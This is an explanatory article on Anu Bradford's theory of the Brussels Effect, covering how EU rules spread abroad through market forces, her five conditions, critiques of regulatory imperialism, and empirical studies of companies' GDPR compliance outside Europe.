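# Anu Bradford's Brussels Effect: how EU rules spread beyond Europe

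## What Bradford claims and where the idea came from

The Brussels Effect is the European Union's ability to set standards for global markets through market forces alone. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term in 2012 and named it after the city where the EU has its main institutions. Bradford argues that the EU makes rules for its own market and foreign companies follow them because they want European customers. Many of those companies then apply the same rules everywhere, though no treaty requires it, because one way of working costs less than several.

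Make-up is one of Bradford's everyday examples. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, applies to every company that wants to enter the EU market. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), Bradford reports that the cosmetics producers Revlon, Unilever and L'Oréal reformulated all their products to comply with it. Americans may therefore be wearing make-up that meets a European standard, whatever American law requires.

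### Three texts

Bradford is a Finnish-American scholar. According to Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* (2013), she practised law in Brussels earlier in her career and joined Columbia's faculty in 2012. Later that year, the Northwestern University Law Review published her article *The Brussels Effect* (2012), which introduced the concept and tried to explain why only the EU could exert this kind of influence across so many areas of law.

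*Exporting Standards*, the shorter version, appeared in the International Review of Law and Economics in 2015. It sets out five conditions for the effect, including a large market and the institutions to enforce rules, and discusses when the EU can rely on markets to spread its rules and when it needs diplomacy. Bradford declined there to judge whether strict standards are desirable. She took up that question in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020) and gave a mostly favourable answer. The book also has four case chapters, on competition, the digital economy, consumer health and safety, and the environment. Patrin, a former consultant who briefed Japanese manufacturers on EU law, reviewed it in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect* (2021) and found that it adds little to Bradford's 2012 theory. In her view, its contribution is the new evidence and the assessment of where the effect is heading.

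### Why the EU makes so many rules

The EU is a union of 27 states (28 until Britain left in 2020). Its core is the single market, in which goods and services should cross borders as easily as they do within one country. Abolishing customs duties is not enough to achieve this, because if each state had its own limits for chemicals or its own law on personal data, a company would still have to change its product or its practices at every border. Common rules remove that obstacle. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes them. The Council, where ministers of the member states sit, and the elected European Parliament pass them into law. The Commission can also sue a state that fails to apply them.

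Bradford (2020) explains in *How the EU Became a Global Regulatory Power*, the first chapter of her book, that a typical EU law has two purposes. An environmental rule, for example, protects the environment and also unifies the market, so companies that want one rulebook and campaigners who want a strict one can support the same bill.

The common rule tends to be strict because states with demanding national laws will not repeal them, and the Commission finds it easier to raise the other states' standards. It sometimes pays those states to agree. In the early 1990s, it offered regional funds to states with low labour standards in return for accepting higher ones. Treaty changes since 1987 have also replaced unanimity with majority voting in many areas, so reluctant states lost their veto there.

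The EU also has a small budget, about 1 percent of its GDP, while US federal spending regularly exceeds 20 percent of American GDP. The Commission cannot buy much influence with so little money, but it can write rules, because companies pay to comply with them and national governments pay for most of the enforcement.

### Companies first, governments afterwards

Bradford distinguishes two forms of the effect. In the de facto Brussels Effect, companies apply EU rules to their business outside the EU even though no law there requires it. In the de jure Brussels Effect, governments outside the EU adopt laws modelled on EU rules.

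Bradford expects companies to adopt EU standards before governments do. Suppose an American exporter has changed all its production to meet an EU standard. At home, it competes with smaller firms that sell only in the United States and never paid for those changes. If Congress adopted the standard, the exporter would have nothing more to pay and its rivals would lose their advantage. The exporter therefore has a reason to lobby for the law, and the smaller firms have a reason to lobby against it. If the law passed, it would be much easier to implement because the exporters would already comply.

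Foreign governments often never adopt the EU's rules as law. Bradford notes that the United States kept its own rules on antitrust, privacy and food safety while much of global business followed the EU's. Where governments do copy EU law, lobbying is only one of the causes. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she added that EU laws make convenient templates. They are detailed and available in many languages, and the EU offers technical assistance with them, so a government with few experts saves work by borrowing them. She also mentioned the EU's political influence and bargaining power. Copied laws are therefore weaker evidence for the theory than they may seem. A government can borrow a template or give in to pressure even if no company at home has adjusted to EU rules first, and in that case market forces alone did not produce the law.

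Bradford calls the general process unilateral regulatory globalization, in which one jurisdiction's rules spread abroad through markets, without negotiated agreements such as treaties or coercion such as sanctions. The process also differs from voluntary imitation. Her example of imitation, taken from the political scientist Beth Simmons, is countries adopting strict rules on bank capital and accounting to attract foreign investors. Those countries wanted the rules, whereas the companies in Bradford's theory would usually prefer a laxer standard but adjust because losing the European market would cost them more. She calls these "involuntary incentives" and places the process somewhere between cooperation and coercion.

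### From California to Brussels

Bradford built on a mechanism that David Vogel, a scholar of business regulation at the University of California, Berkeley, described in 1995. It was the opposite of the race to the bottom that critics of globalization had long feared, in which countries weaken their rules to attract business. California had a large market and strict consumer and environmental rules, and manufacturers who wanted to sell there often built everything to its standard because a single production process was cheaper. Vogel called this the California Effect. Bradford adopted his points about market size and economies of scale, and she also credits him with the idea that exporters then lobby at home.

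Bradford mainly added an account of when the effect happens. In her view, besides a big market, the regulator needs capable institutions, the will to use them, and a target that cannot move away, such as consumers. Economies of scale can lead a company to keep a single standard, but so can legal and technical obstacles to using several. Vogel and Robert Kagan had written in 2004 that the effect reached only a small subset of environmental laws, whereas Bradford also found it in privacy, competition and food safety. Unlike California, which Washington can overrule, the EU has no government above it with that power.

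Bradford's boldest prediction is that when large powers disagree, the stricter regulator prevails and no rival standards form, provided her conditions are met. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, had argued in 2005 that standards converge when the great powers agree. When they disagree, as Bradford summarises him, rival standards emerge and each side looks for allies until one camp is large enough to make the other switch. Bradford expects the stricter rule to win because a product that satisfies it usually satisfies the laxer one as well, so the company needs only one version. The laxer government has no good response, because exporters ignore its rule if it keeps it, and if it adopts a rule stricter than the EU's, it ends up even further from the standard it wanted.

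This works for rules that differ in degree, such as limits on a chemical, but less well for rules that contradict each other, such as online speech laws when one country bans a post that another protects. In the 2021 interview, Bradford accepted that competing regulatory centres for the internet are to some extent inevitable, which is close to what Drezner would predict. Strictness alone also doesn't determine which rules spread. In the same interview, she observed that American technology companies do not adopt China's stricter speech rules worldwide, because their users reject the values behind them.

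Lax rules can also spread. Kohl (2026), in *Trump's EU foreign policy, implicated scholarship and the 'Brussels Effect'*, describes a "Washington Effect". She writes that more than 60 jurisdictions have adopted the American rule that shields online platforms from liability for what their users publish, and that American platforms operated in Europe for decades with few legal restraints built into their services. If she is right, the stricter regulator prevails only after it decides to regulate.

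### Other routes for EU rules

Bradford recognizes that some EU rules spread abroad through channels other than markets. States that want to join the EU have to adopt its law. Trade and partnership agreements also spread its rules. *In the EU's Image?*, a collection on the trade agreements, presents them as the means by which a power without much military strength projects its interests. International standards bodies are another channel. Bradford's example is EMAS, a 1993 European scheme under which companies disclose their environmental record. European companies and environmental groups campaigned together for foreign competitors to face the same demands, and Bradford reports that the International Organization for Standardization adopted the scheme as a global standard in 1996.

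Such routes are slow because other governments have to consent, and treaties are hard to enforce. Bradford therefore expects the EU to use them mostly where markets cannot spread its rules. The most likely case is a product that the EU exports more than it imports. The countries that buy it sell little of it in Europe, so their own producers have no reason to adopt EU rules, but European exporters would like those countries to have them. She also expects the EU to use diplomacy where lax rules abroad harm Europe, as with China's greenhouse gas emissions, and on moral causes such as human rights. Finally, the EU may use a treaty to lock in a standard that markets are already spreading, while its own market still has influence.

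Lucian Cernat and Hannah Preuss have tried to measure how well European standards compete with Chinese ones in Africa. Members of the World Trade Organization must notify the others when their product rules depart from international standards. Cernat and Preuss went through all such notifications by African countries for telecommunications equipment and construction materials and recorded whose standards the governments had used. Claussen (2026), in *International Regulatory Geopolitics*, reports that variations on international standards accounted for more than half of the telecommunications notifications and African standards for 34 percent, while in construction materials African standards led with 42 percent and European ones came second with 26 percent.

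Cernat and Preuss conclude that the EU is ahead of China in these sectors, but the lead is modest, since European standards did not rank first in either. The notifications record only what governments write into regulations, so they cannot capture companies that follow EU rules voluntarily. Claussen notes that a power may also exert its influence inside the international bodies, which a count like this would miss. She is referring to the United States, but the same could be true of the EU.

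### The charge of regulatory imperialism

Critics have long described the spread of EU rules as a form of imperialism. In 2005 Lawrence Kogan likened the EU's environmental and food safety rules to a return to colonial practice, and in 2007 the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Regulatory Imperialism". The current version of this criticism comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favours light regulation of technology. Its *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, published in January 2026, argues that economic pressure leads poorer countries to adopt EU-style digital rules that they had no say in writing. *The 'Brussels Effect' and imperialism of expediency*, from South Africa's Free Market Foundation, makes a similar complaint.

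ITIF's main example of pressure is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. The Commission decides under the GDPR whether another country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. If it is, personal data can flow there freely. If not, companies need costly legal arrangements for each transfer. ITIF counted 16 such decisions in force, and only those for Argentina and Uruguay covered countries in the Global South. Kenya, India and South Africa had passed GDPR-style laws but still had no such decision.

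Its evidence on costs is uneven. The largest figures come from a study of restrictions on data flows between 2013 and 2018, which put the loss of gross output at 9.1 percent in South Africa and 7.8 percent in Indonesia. The GDPR began to apply only in 2018, so these figures can't be used to measure the cost of copying it. The material on weak institutions is more convincing. Kenya's data protection authority reported a resource gap of 76 percent. Cape Verde's issued more than 1,300 authorisations for international transfers in 2022 and no fines, which suggests that it processed companies' paperwork but gave citizens little protection. According to an academic estimate in *The Brussels effect in Africa* (2025), open data flows could raise trade in digital services within the continent by 10.3 percent, or about $125 million. The paper also recommends technical assistance to help lower-income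 countries with compliance costs.

Bradford answers the charge of imperialism by arguing that the effect began as a by-product. When the Commission recommended common rules on data processing in 1981, it was concerned that differing national laws would distort the common market. Its 2001 paper on chemicals likewise listed preventing the fragmentation of the internal market among its goals. Bradford argues that the EU would have passed these laws anyway, and that companies applied them abroad for their own reasons. Kohl goes further in the EU's defence. She writes that every state applies its rules to foreign sellers on its territory, and that what those sellers do elsewhere is their commercial decision. She blames Bradford's story of a Europe that "rules the world" for making ordinary regulation look like overreach.

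Bradford's own research shows that the by-product argument is strong for the early decades and weaker for the present. From about 2007 the Commission began to treat the single market in its papers as a means of shaping global norms, and in 2017 Věra Jourová, the commissioner in charge of data protection, said that "we want to set the global standard". Bradford accepts that the EU now has a conscious external agenda alongside its internal one. She thinks a wish to protect European companies from rivals whose rules cost less to follow explains much of it. It is doubtful whether those companies benefit. *Brussels Defect Instead of Brussels Effect* (Kullas, Küsters and Spiegelhalter, 2026) surveyed companies and concluded that the effect exists but is not a reliable competitive advantage.

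The origin of a rule also doesn't settle who should bear its costs. A Kenyan start-up pays for compliance whether or not EU officials meant the rule to affect Kenya. Market forces also don't explain the Commission's decisions on data transfers well, because officials grant or withhold them. At the end of *Exporting Standards*, Bradford speaks of "soft coercion" that goes against the preferences of the EU's trading partners. She concedes that the result may be inefficiently strict rules worldwide, and that foreigners may find it disconcerting to have unelected European officials decide what reaches their shops. Patrin is more worried about this than Bradford is. She argues that even Europeans dispute how far they can hold the EU's decision-makers to account, and that the Brussels Effect extends this problem to people who have no vote in the EU.

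## The five conditions and how they work together

In Bradford's theory, a jurisdiction can set global standards only if five conditions all hold. It needs a large market, the regulatory capacity to make and enforce rules, and a preference for strict ones. It must regulate inelastic targets, meaning things that cannot easily move to escape a rule. Companies must also find it impossible or too costly to keep different standards for different markets, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

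When the EU passes a strict rule, a foreign company has to make two decisions, which Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) set out as a decision tree in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. The company decides whether to stay in the EU market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant version everywhere or make another version for the rest of the world. Bradford's first four conditions explain why companies stay and comply in Europe, but only the fifth, non-divisibility, explains why a company would also follow the rule in Brazil or Texas.

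### Market size

A company stays in a market when the profit from selling there exceeds the cost of adjusting to the local rules. In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford put the EU's GDP at about $17 trillion, ahead of the United States at $15 trillion and China at $8 trillion. Britain has since left and the American economy has overtaken the EU's, but few large exporters could easily replace their European customers. For any one company, total GDP matters less than how its European sales compare with what it sells, or could sell, elsewhere.

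The EU's End-of-life Vehicles Directive regulates the recyclable parts and toxic heavy metals in cars. Bradford reports that it had almost no effect on American carmakers, who sold virtually no cars to the EU, but that EU rules changed how Korean and Japanese carmakers behaved because they had a strong presence there.

Siegmann and Anderljung add that the industry must contain companies that sell both inside and outside the EU. Chemicals companies do, and REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, spread widely. The metal industry is mostly regional, so there were hardly any companies to spread EU rules on metals abroad.

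A company can also withhold a single product from the EU, avoiding the new rule for that product while keeping its existing European business. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets, the EU will only have itself to blame* observes that technology companies increasingly withhold innovative services from European consumers and blame EU law for it. The think tank still considers the EU's pull largely intact, since Europe imports more digital services than anyone else.

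### Regulatory capacity

A big market gives a government influence only if the government has the experts to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. The strongest penalty is exclusion from the market. Bradford expects institutions in the fast-growing Asian economies to take time to catch up with GDP.

Enforcement of toy safety rules can differ greatly even when the rules are similar. Siegmann and Anderljung cite research that found similar legal standards in Europe and the United States but ten times as many recalls of Chinese toys in the EU. Differences in what each side imports may explain part of the gap, but a manufacturer has more reason to fear the European authorities.

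The EU's capacity is greatest in trade and competition policy and much weaker where member states have kept their powers. Bradford gives the example of corporate tax, where the EU cannot export a common standard if its members have not given it the authority to set one.

Differences between national rules within the EU also weaken its capacity, because each rule then covers only part of the market. Siegmann and Anderljung, citing the political scientist Alasdair Young, write that EU food safety standards show no Brussels Effect, partly for this reason. Bradford counts food safety among the EU's successes. Both may be right about different rules, since "food safety" covers everything from hygiene standards to genetically modified crops. This is a reason not to judge the theory by whole policy areas.

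### A preference for strict rules

Some governments have the capacity to regulate but choose not to. Until the 1980s, the United States set the global norms for consumer and environmental protection, and European companies adjusted to them. The United States then kept its large market and capable agencies but stopped tightening its rules, while the EU kept tightening its own.

Bradford attributes this partly to different attitudes to risk. American agencies generally have to quantify a risk and show that the benefits of a rule outweigh its costs. The EU follows the precautionary principle, which allows it to act on reasonable grounds for concern before the science is certain. Wealth matters too, because richer countries can more easily afford to protect consumers at the expense of company profits. In the 2021 interview, Bradford therefore expected a similar effect from Beijing to take a long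 time, even if China opened its market and copied the EU's approach.

When EU countries disagree about how strict to be, the EU may have no common rule to export. When Bradford wrote *Exporting Standards*, Ireland taxed corporate profits at 12.5 percent and opposed harmonization, while France taxed them at 34 percent and supported it. In other areas, another power has stricter rules than the EU. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, was widely seen as the world's strictest law on corporate governance, so companies followed American rules in that field.

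Sometimes two governments are each stricter on a different point. A company that cannot separate its markets then has to follow the stricter rule on each point, so its overall standard is stricter than either government requires.

### Inelastic targets

Strict rules can drive business away. Bradford argues that the EU mostly avoids this because it regulates consumer markets, and consumers rarely move abroad to escape a product safety law. A company that wants to sell to them has to meet the rule wherever its factory or headquarters is.

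Capital moves more easily. If the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could shift their business to financial centres outside it, and the tax would apply to fewer trades. The EU has never adopted such a tax, so this remains a prediction. Bradford also points out that owners can change a ship's flag or a company's place of incorporation to get a better rule. Scholars disagree about whether the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act raised standards worldwide or drove foreign listings away from American stock exchanges.

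Corporate tax has the same problem, because companies could incorporate elsewhere if the EU set a high common rate. Member states have also kept the power to tax, and they disagree about the rate. Corporate tax is a poor test of any single condition because three conditions are missing at once.

Inelasticity may not be a separate condition. Siegmann and Anderljung treat it as part of what determines the size of the market after the rule takes effect. If buyers leave, or stop buying because the product has become more expensive or worse, the market shrinks and companies have less reason to stay. On this view, Bradford's first and fourth conditions, market size and inelasticity, both help determine how much profit a company would lose by leaving.

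Market size and inelastic targets overlap as conditions, but the distinction is still useful to a legislator. A jurisdiction may have a huge volume of financial trading and lose much of it by taxing it, yet keep nearly all its toy buyers when it regulates toys. Market size before the rule would not reveal that difference. Bradford's version of the condition is also too narrow, because, as Siegmann and Anderljung point out, customers outside the EU react too. If they can buy a cheaper product that ignores the EU's rules, a company has a reason to offer them one, even if European consumers stay in the EU market.

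### Non-divisibility

Labour law meets the first four conditions but not the fifth. A foreign company that employs people in Europe has to follow European rules on working hours and holidays. It can easily keep different rules at home, because a single global minimum wage would bring it few economies of scale. Film distributors similarly used DVD region codes to keep prices, release dates and content different between regions. In such cases the EU can make companies comply within Europe, but its rules do not spread further.

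Bradford said in the interview that non-divisibility "does the most analytical work" in her theory. She distinguishes several reasons a company might keep one standard.

**Legal.** Some transactions cannot go ahead in one country and not in another. In 2001, General Electric tried to buy Honeywell, another American company, for $42 billion. The European Commission prohibited the deal on 3 July in *General Electric/Honeywell* (2001). General Electric (2001) protested that the United States, Canada and nearly a dozen other jurisdictions had approved it. The head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division objected the same day in *Statement by Assistant Attorney General Charles A. James on the EU's Decision* (James, 2001), saying that the merger, with the changes the department had demanded, would have been good for consumers. The Commission's ban still ended the deal, because two companies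 cannot merge in America and remain separate in Europe. An EU court later upheld the ban, although it disagreed with parts of the Commission's reasoning, according to *Europees Hof bevestigt verbod op fusie tussen General Electric en Honeywell*, a notice on the Dutch site Parlement.com.

The General Electric case is a strong example of European power but a less typical one of the Brussels Effect. The Commission blocked the deal, as any other authority with a comparable hold over the companies could have done. General Electric did not calculate that following one standard was cheaper than following two.

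Competition law does not always work this way. Bradford also cites the Commission's 2004 decision against Microsoft as evidence that the EU can dictate how dominant companies behave worldwide. Part of that decision concerned Windows Media Player, which Microsoft included in its operating system. *The EU Microsoft Antitrust Case* (Economides, 2007) describes how the Commission made Microsoft sell a version of Windows without the player in Europe. Few people there bought this version, called "Windows N", which made up less than 1 percent of Windows sales, and Microsoft could leave its product unchanged in the rest of the world.

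Google had similar freedom after the Commission found that it had favoured its own price-comparison service in search results. According to the National Law Review's *Google and the Trans-Atlantic Antitrust Abyss* (2019), the Commission fined the company €2.42 billion in June 2017 and gave it 90 days to end the abuse. Google had to treat rival services no less favourably than its own but could choose the technical means. *Antitrust remedies in digital markets*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld, explains that Google put its comparison site into a separate unit called Google Shopping Europe. A search engine can show different pages in different countries, so Google could confine the remedy to Europe. In all three cases the Commission used competition law against a large American company, but one result was worldwide and the other two were European because the companies differed in how easily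 they could treat Europe separately.

A company may be technically unable to separate its European operations from the rest. Bradford's main example is data. She argues that Google had trouble isolating the data it collected in the EU, so it adjusted its global operations to European privacy standards. The GDPR strengthens this tendency by requiring companies to build privacy into the design of their products.

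Technical obstacles can disappear, though, and strict rules give companies a reason to remove them. Bradford acknowledges that technology firms may learn to separate what they once had to treat as a whole. Rules on where companies must store data could speed this up. Meyer (2026), in *Regulatory Power Beyond the Brussels Effect*, examines how such rules restructure global cloud services. A provider that has already built a separate European system has done some of the work needed to treat Europeans differently.

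**Economic non-divisibility** occurs when a company could make two versions of a product but saves money by making one. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would comply with REACH, wherever it sold the chemicals. Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95 percent of its production, which suggests it found separate standards worthwhile for the remaining 5 percent.

Genetically modified crops are hard to divide between markets. An American farmer who grew one variety for export to Europe and another for sale at home would have to keep the fields far enough apart to stop pollen drifting between them, and use separate equipment, storage and shipping containers all the way to the buyer. Bradford reports that some farmers avoid this expense by growing only genetically modified varieties that the EU has approved, even for customers elsewhere. Others presumably accept the cost or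 give up the European market, so the EU rule's effect on crops sold outside Europe can vary from farm to farm.

**Reputational.** *Exporting Standards* mentions in passing that using one standard helps a company keep a uniform brand, but by 2021 Bradford gave reputation more weight. She said that some companies could afford to make two versions but don't want to tell consumers elsewhere that their interests matter less than Europeans'. High standards can also attract customers. Siegmann and Anderljung note that buyers in Australia and New Zealand see the CE mark, the EU's safety label, as a sign of quality, but that buyers elsewhere may be unwilling to pay more for it.

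### A worked example

The economic case comes down to arithmetic. The firm below and its figures are the author's illustration, not Bradford's.

A firm sells 1 million units a year in the EU and 3 million elsewhere. A new EU rule makes each unit cost €2 more to produce. For €8 million a year, the firm could add a second production line and keep making the old version for customers outside the EU. If it left the EU, it would lose €15 million in profit.

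If it makes only the strict version, it pays €2 extra on 4 million units, or €8 million. If it makes two versions, it pays €2 million extra on its European units and €8 million for the second line, or €10 million in total. It therefore stays in the EU and sells the strict version everywhere. Now suppose it sells 5 million units elsewhere:

| The firm's choice | Cost with 3 million units sold elsewhere | Cost with 5 million units sold elsewhere |
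|---|---|---|
| One strict version | €8 million | €12 million |
| Two versions | €10 million | €10 million |
| Leave the EU | €15 million | €15 million |

With the larger foreign market, the firm splits its product. Europeans get the strict version and everyone else gets the old one.

The European units cost €2 million extra whether the firm makes one version or two, so they cancel out of that comparison. If the extra cost per unit is *c*, the number of units sold elsewhere is *N* and the second line costs *F*, the firm makes one version when *c* × *N* is less than *F*. Here the threshold is 4 million units. The European market is large enough to keep the firm from leaving, but growth in the rest of the world makes a single strict version more expensive. Siegmann and Anderljung conclude more generally that the effect becomes more likely as the EU market grows and less likely as the market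 outside it grows. The EU's shrinking share of the world economy could therefore weaken the effect even if no company left Europe.

The strict version's reputation can make producing a single version the cheaper choice again. If customers elsewhere would pay 50 cents more for the strict version, the firm with 5 million foreign sales would earn an extra €2.5 million. The net cost of making one version would fall to €9.5 million, slightly less than the cost of two. If foreign customers like the strict version less, making two versions can become the better choice. The example also assumes that the strict version is legal everywhere, since a foreign law that conflicts with the EU's would force the firm to make two versions whatever they cost.

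Bradford regards market size and non-divisibility as largely given, and the other three conditions as political choices. Ylönen, in *Reconceptualizing the Brussels Effect amidst the looming tech oligarchy*, instead examines which conditions outsiders can influence. He argues that companies and foreign governments can do little about the size of the EU market or the immobility of its consumers, but they can weaken the EU's regulatory capacity by hiring away skilled officials, soften its standards through lobbying and lawsuits, and use trade policy to undermine non-divisibility. In the example, a foreign government could do this by subsidizing the second production line.

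### How much the law itself does

Bradford's list leaves out another political choice, legislators' decision about whom a law covers. Hadjiyianni (2021), in *The European Union as a Global Regulatory Power*, objects that Bradford sees the effect as passive, when the EU also actively extends its rules abroad. She argues that legislators' design of these laws and the EU Court of Justice's permissive attitude to them often determine how far the effect reaches. Bradford thinks the Court is mostly concerned with the EU itself and that any external effect of its rulings is an afterthought. That may be true of the judges' motives, but a ruling that lets a law cover foreign companies has the same consequences whatever the judges intended.

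EU digital laws now apply to foreign companies more often than they used to. In *Where EU digital law stops*, Schrepel (2026) reviewed 34 EU digital acts in August 2026 and extracted 273 rules that determine their scope. Twenty of the acts reach companies with no establishment in the EU, such as an office or subsidiary, but none of the five adopted between 2000 and 2015 do. Twelve acts require foreign companies to keep a representative in the EU who deals with the authorities and, under several of the acts, bears liability for the company. The GDPR introduced the modern form of this duty in 2016 and was the only act to include it until 2021.

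This supports Hadjiyianni's objection for digital services in particular. A product rule binds foreign manufacturers without any special clause because customs officers can stop a dangerous toy at the border. Websites don't go through customs, so if a law covers only companies established in the EU, a foreign company can serve millions of Europeans without following it, however large the EU market is. Siegmann and Anderljung agree that a broad scope strengthens the effect, because the rule then covers more of a company's business.

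Schrepel's count is limited evidence, however. It measures what legislators wrote, which companies may ignore, and its largest single group, 72 of the 273 rules, consists of exemptions. Siegmann and Anderljung also point out that many EU product safety laws spread abroad with only a modest reach beyond the EU's borders, so a broad scope is not always necessary. Most importantly, a law that covers only a foreign company's dealings with Europeans leaves the company free to treat everyone else differently. A broad scope can partly substitute for Bradford's first four conditions, but it cannot replace the fifth unless the law also covers what the company does elsewhere.

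Some laws now come close to that. Schrepel describes a Californian company that sells software for screening job applicants to an employer in Texas. If the employer uses the resulting scores to fill a post in Paris, the software company falls under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, although it has no European customer. Complying for that job is not the de facto Brussels Effect as Bradford defines it, because the law applies to the company. The effect would occur if the company also followed the Act when the employer was hiring only in Texas.

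## Data protection: what companies and governments outside the EU did

Data protection is a good test of Bradford's theory because the EU's law changed on a known date and much of companies' response is visible on their websites. On 25 May 2018, the GDPR replaced a 1995 directive that each member state had written into its own national law.

### What the GDPR requires and whom it binds

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to process personal data (information about an identifiable person). For the advertising and analytics tools that follow people from one website to another, that ground is usually the user's consent. Companies must tell people what they collect and why. People can ask for a copy of their data, have it corrected or deleted, move it to another company, or complain to a national data protection authority. Since 2009, another EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, has required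 consent for most cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's device. Websites usually ask for this consent with a cookie banner.

Some of these duties, such as giving people a copy of their data, already existed under the 1995 directive. The penalties changed more. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues explain in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (2020) that maximum fines used to range from about €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the member state. The GDPR raised the maximum to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also makes websites share responsibility for what outside providers such as Google or Facebook do with visitors' data.

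The GDPR binds companies established in the EU and foreign companies that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. It does not cover an American company's dealings with a customer in the United States. If the company gives that customer the GDPR's rights anyway, this is an example of the de facto Brussels Effect. A European company that does the same is not an example, because the GDPR already requires it to.

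Bradford treats the GDPR as a leading case because it seems to meet all five of her conditions. Its higher fines strengthened the EU's regulatory capacity, and she considers data hard to divide between markets. In spring 2018, Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies to comply with the GDPR and applied them worldwide. She and others took this as evidence for the Brussels Effect.

Other large companies treated European and American users differently. Amazon rewrote the policies on its European sites three days before the GDPR began to apply but did not change its American policy. WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, posted a new policy on its German site but did not update the American version until January 2020. Pinterest changed its policy for everyone but gave several of the new rights only to users in Europe.

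### What companies promised

In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter (2022) examined whether most American services had behaved like Google or like Amazon. He collected weekly copies of the privacy policies of 693 websites from late November 2017 to October 2019. Companies outside the EU ran 357 of these sites, which were popular in the United States. The others were aimed at German and British users and served mostly as a comparison. Between April and July 2018, the American policies grew by an average of 17 percent and the European ones by 60 percent.

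Longer policies do not necessarily give people more rights, so Frankenreiter also had coders check 150 of the American sites by hand against nine GDPR requirements, once for European users and once for American users. In October 2018, the average site met 2.98 of the nine requirements for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans. The European sites in the sample, which had to comply, averaged only 6.13.

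Only 58 of the 150 sites treated Europeans better, and many of the rest promised little to anyone. Frankenreiter's conclusion that most American services treat Europeans better is therefore too broad. It holds only for the sites that strengthened their policies in 2018, most of which reserved at least some of the new rights for Europeans.

In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) compared the privacy policies on firms' American and European websites and found that 75 percent of the firms used the same policy on both. The sample had 177 firms, according to NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, an interview with the two researchers. Identical policies do not necessarily mean that a firm gives Americans the GDPR's protections. Pinterest gives everyone the same text but gives Europeans more rights, and a firm that ignored the GDPR on both sites would also have identical policies. Davis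 said in the interview that many American policies still do not reflect compliance with the GDPR.

The studies also disagree about why some companies chose a single standard. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis consider their results consistent with Bradford's explanation that keeping different standards within one firm is expensive. Frankenreiter tested this explanation on the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies. If cost were the main reason, small sites should be the most likely to use one standard, because they have fewer users to spread the cost of a second system across. Sites with many European visitors should also be more likely to use one. Frankenreiter found that larger sites were more likely to use one standard, and that the share of European visitors made no significant difference.

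Dating and adult sites were especially likely to give everyone the same rights. Frankenreiter suggests that their customers care more about privacy, which fits the reputational reason that Bradford came to stress. His test is not decisive, since 70 sites is a small sample and a large company may also have more complicated systems to separate. But it gives reason not to assume that a company with one global policy was unable to maintain two.

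Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that the strongest predictor was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU. They suggest that lawyers and compliance staff in European offices pass their norms on to American colleagues. A European office can also bring some of a company's data processing directly under the GDPR, so legal duty may explain part of this pattern.

### What companies did

Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and recorded the requests each site sent to outside technology providers when a page loaded. After the GDPR took effect, websites contacted fewer providers, even when they served audiences outside the EU and the law did not bind them. The total number of providers soon resumed its earlier growth, but the fall in cookies from outside providers lasted through the remaining six months of the study.

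*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Rennes School of Business' summary of the published version, describes these foreign websites as complying with the GDPR. The data don't show compliance, because a site can drop a few trackers and still never ask for consent. The summary also reports that Google lost less business than other providers and gained market share in advertising and analytics.

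*Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests* (Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues, 2021) describes how 17 volunteers in Canada and the EU sent airlines and social media companies 80 requests for their own personal data in April and May 2018. Canada served as a comparison because its federal privacy law had not changed. Twenty companies received requests from both places, and 12 of them gave both the same or very similar answers. Of the other eight, four gave the European the more helpful answer and four gave it to the Canadian.

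Mahieu and colleagues then compared the answers with data from 2013 and found that the share of helpful answers had risen from 20 to 36 percent. Using a statistical model, they estimated a 91 percent probability that answers had improved where EU law applied and an 82 percent probability where it did not. The second figure is suggestive, but it leaves an almost one-in-five chance that answers did not improve, and the earlier Canadian data covered only 11 requests, all to social media companies.

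Before 2018, Canadian law already gave Canadians a right to their data, as European law did for Europeans, but companies often ignored it. Mahieu and colleagues therefore believe that the EU influenced companies mainly through the threat of stronger enforcement, which would mean that the GDPR helped Canadians use the right they already had.

The most recent of these studies shows a sharper divide between Europe and elsewhere. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) loaded the same popular websites from servers in ten countries in January 2025. Of the 420 sites that worked in every country, 119 (28 percent) showed a cookie banner in all ten, 97 showed none in any country, and 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain, the two EU countries in the study.

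When visited from the EU, the sites connected to an average of 4.8 trackers, compared with 9.7 when visited from elsewhere. The researchers did not click on any banners. The gap partly reflects different defaults, because EU rules require visitors to consent to tracking, while California's allow tracking until visitors opt out. Yu and colleagues call the result a moderate Brussels effect but mainly a "Brussels shield", which protects people in Europe and does little for anyone else.

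Even the 28 percent may overstate the EU's influence. Yu and colleagues counted any visible notice about data collection as a banner, and nearly all the countries they studied require some kind of notice. A banner can also offer different protection in different places. On a sample of 36 sites, ignoring the banner instead of accepting it reduced tracker connections by 48.5 percent in Germany but only 21.1 percent in California.

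### Why the results differ

Frankenreiter found that companies mostly treated EU users separately, while Peukert and colleagues found less tracking even on websites outside the GDPR's reach. The results may differ because the researchers measured different things. A company can easily limit a right that people have to request, such as deletion, by asking where they live. Frankenreiter notes that changes to how a website is built are harder to confine to one region, and that his method would miss them.

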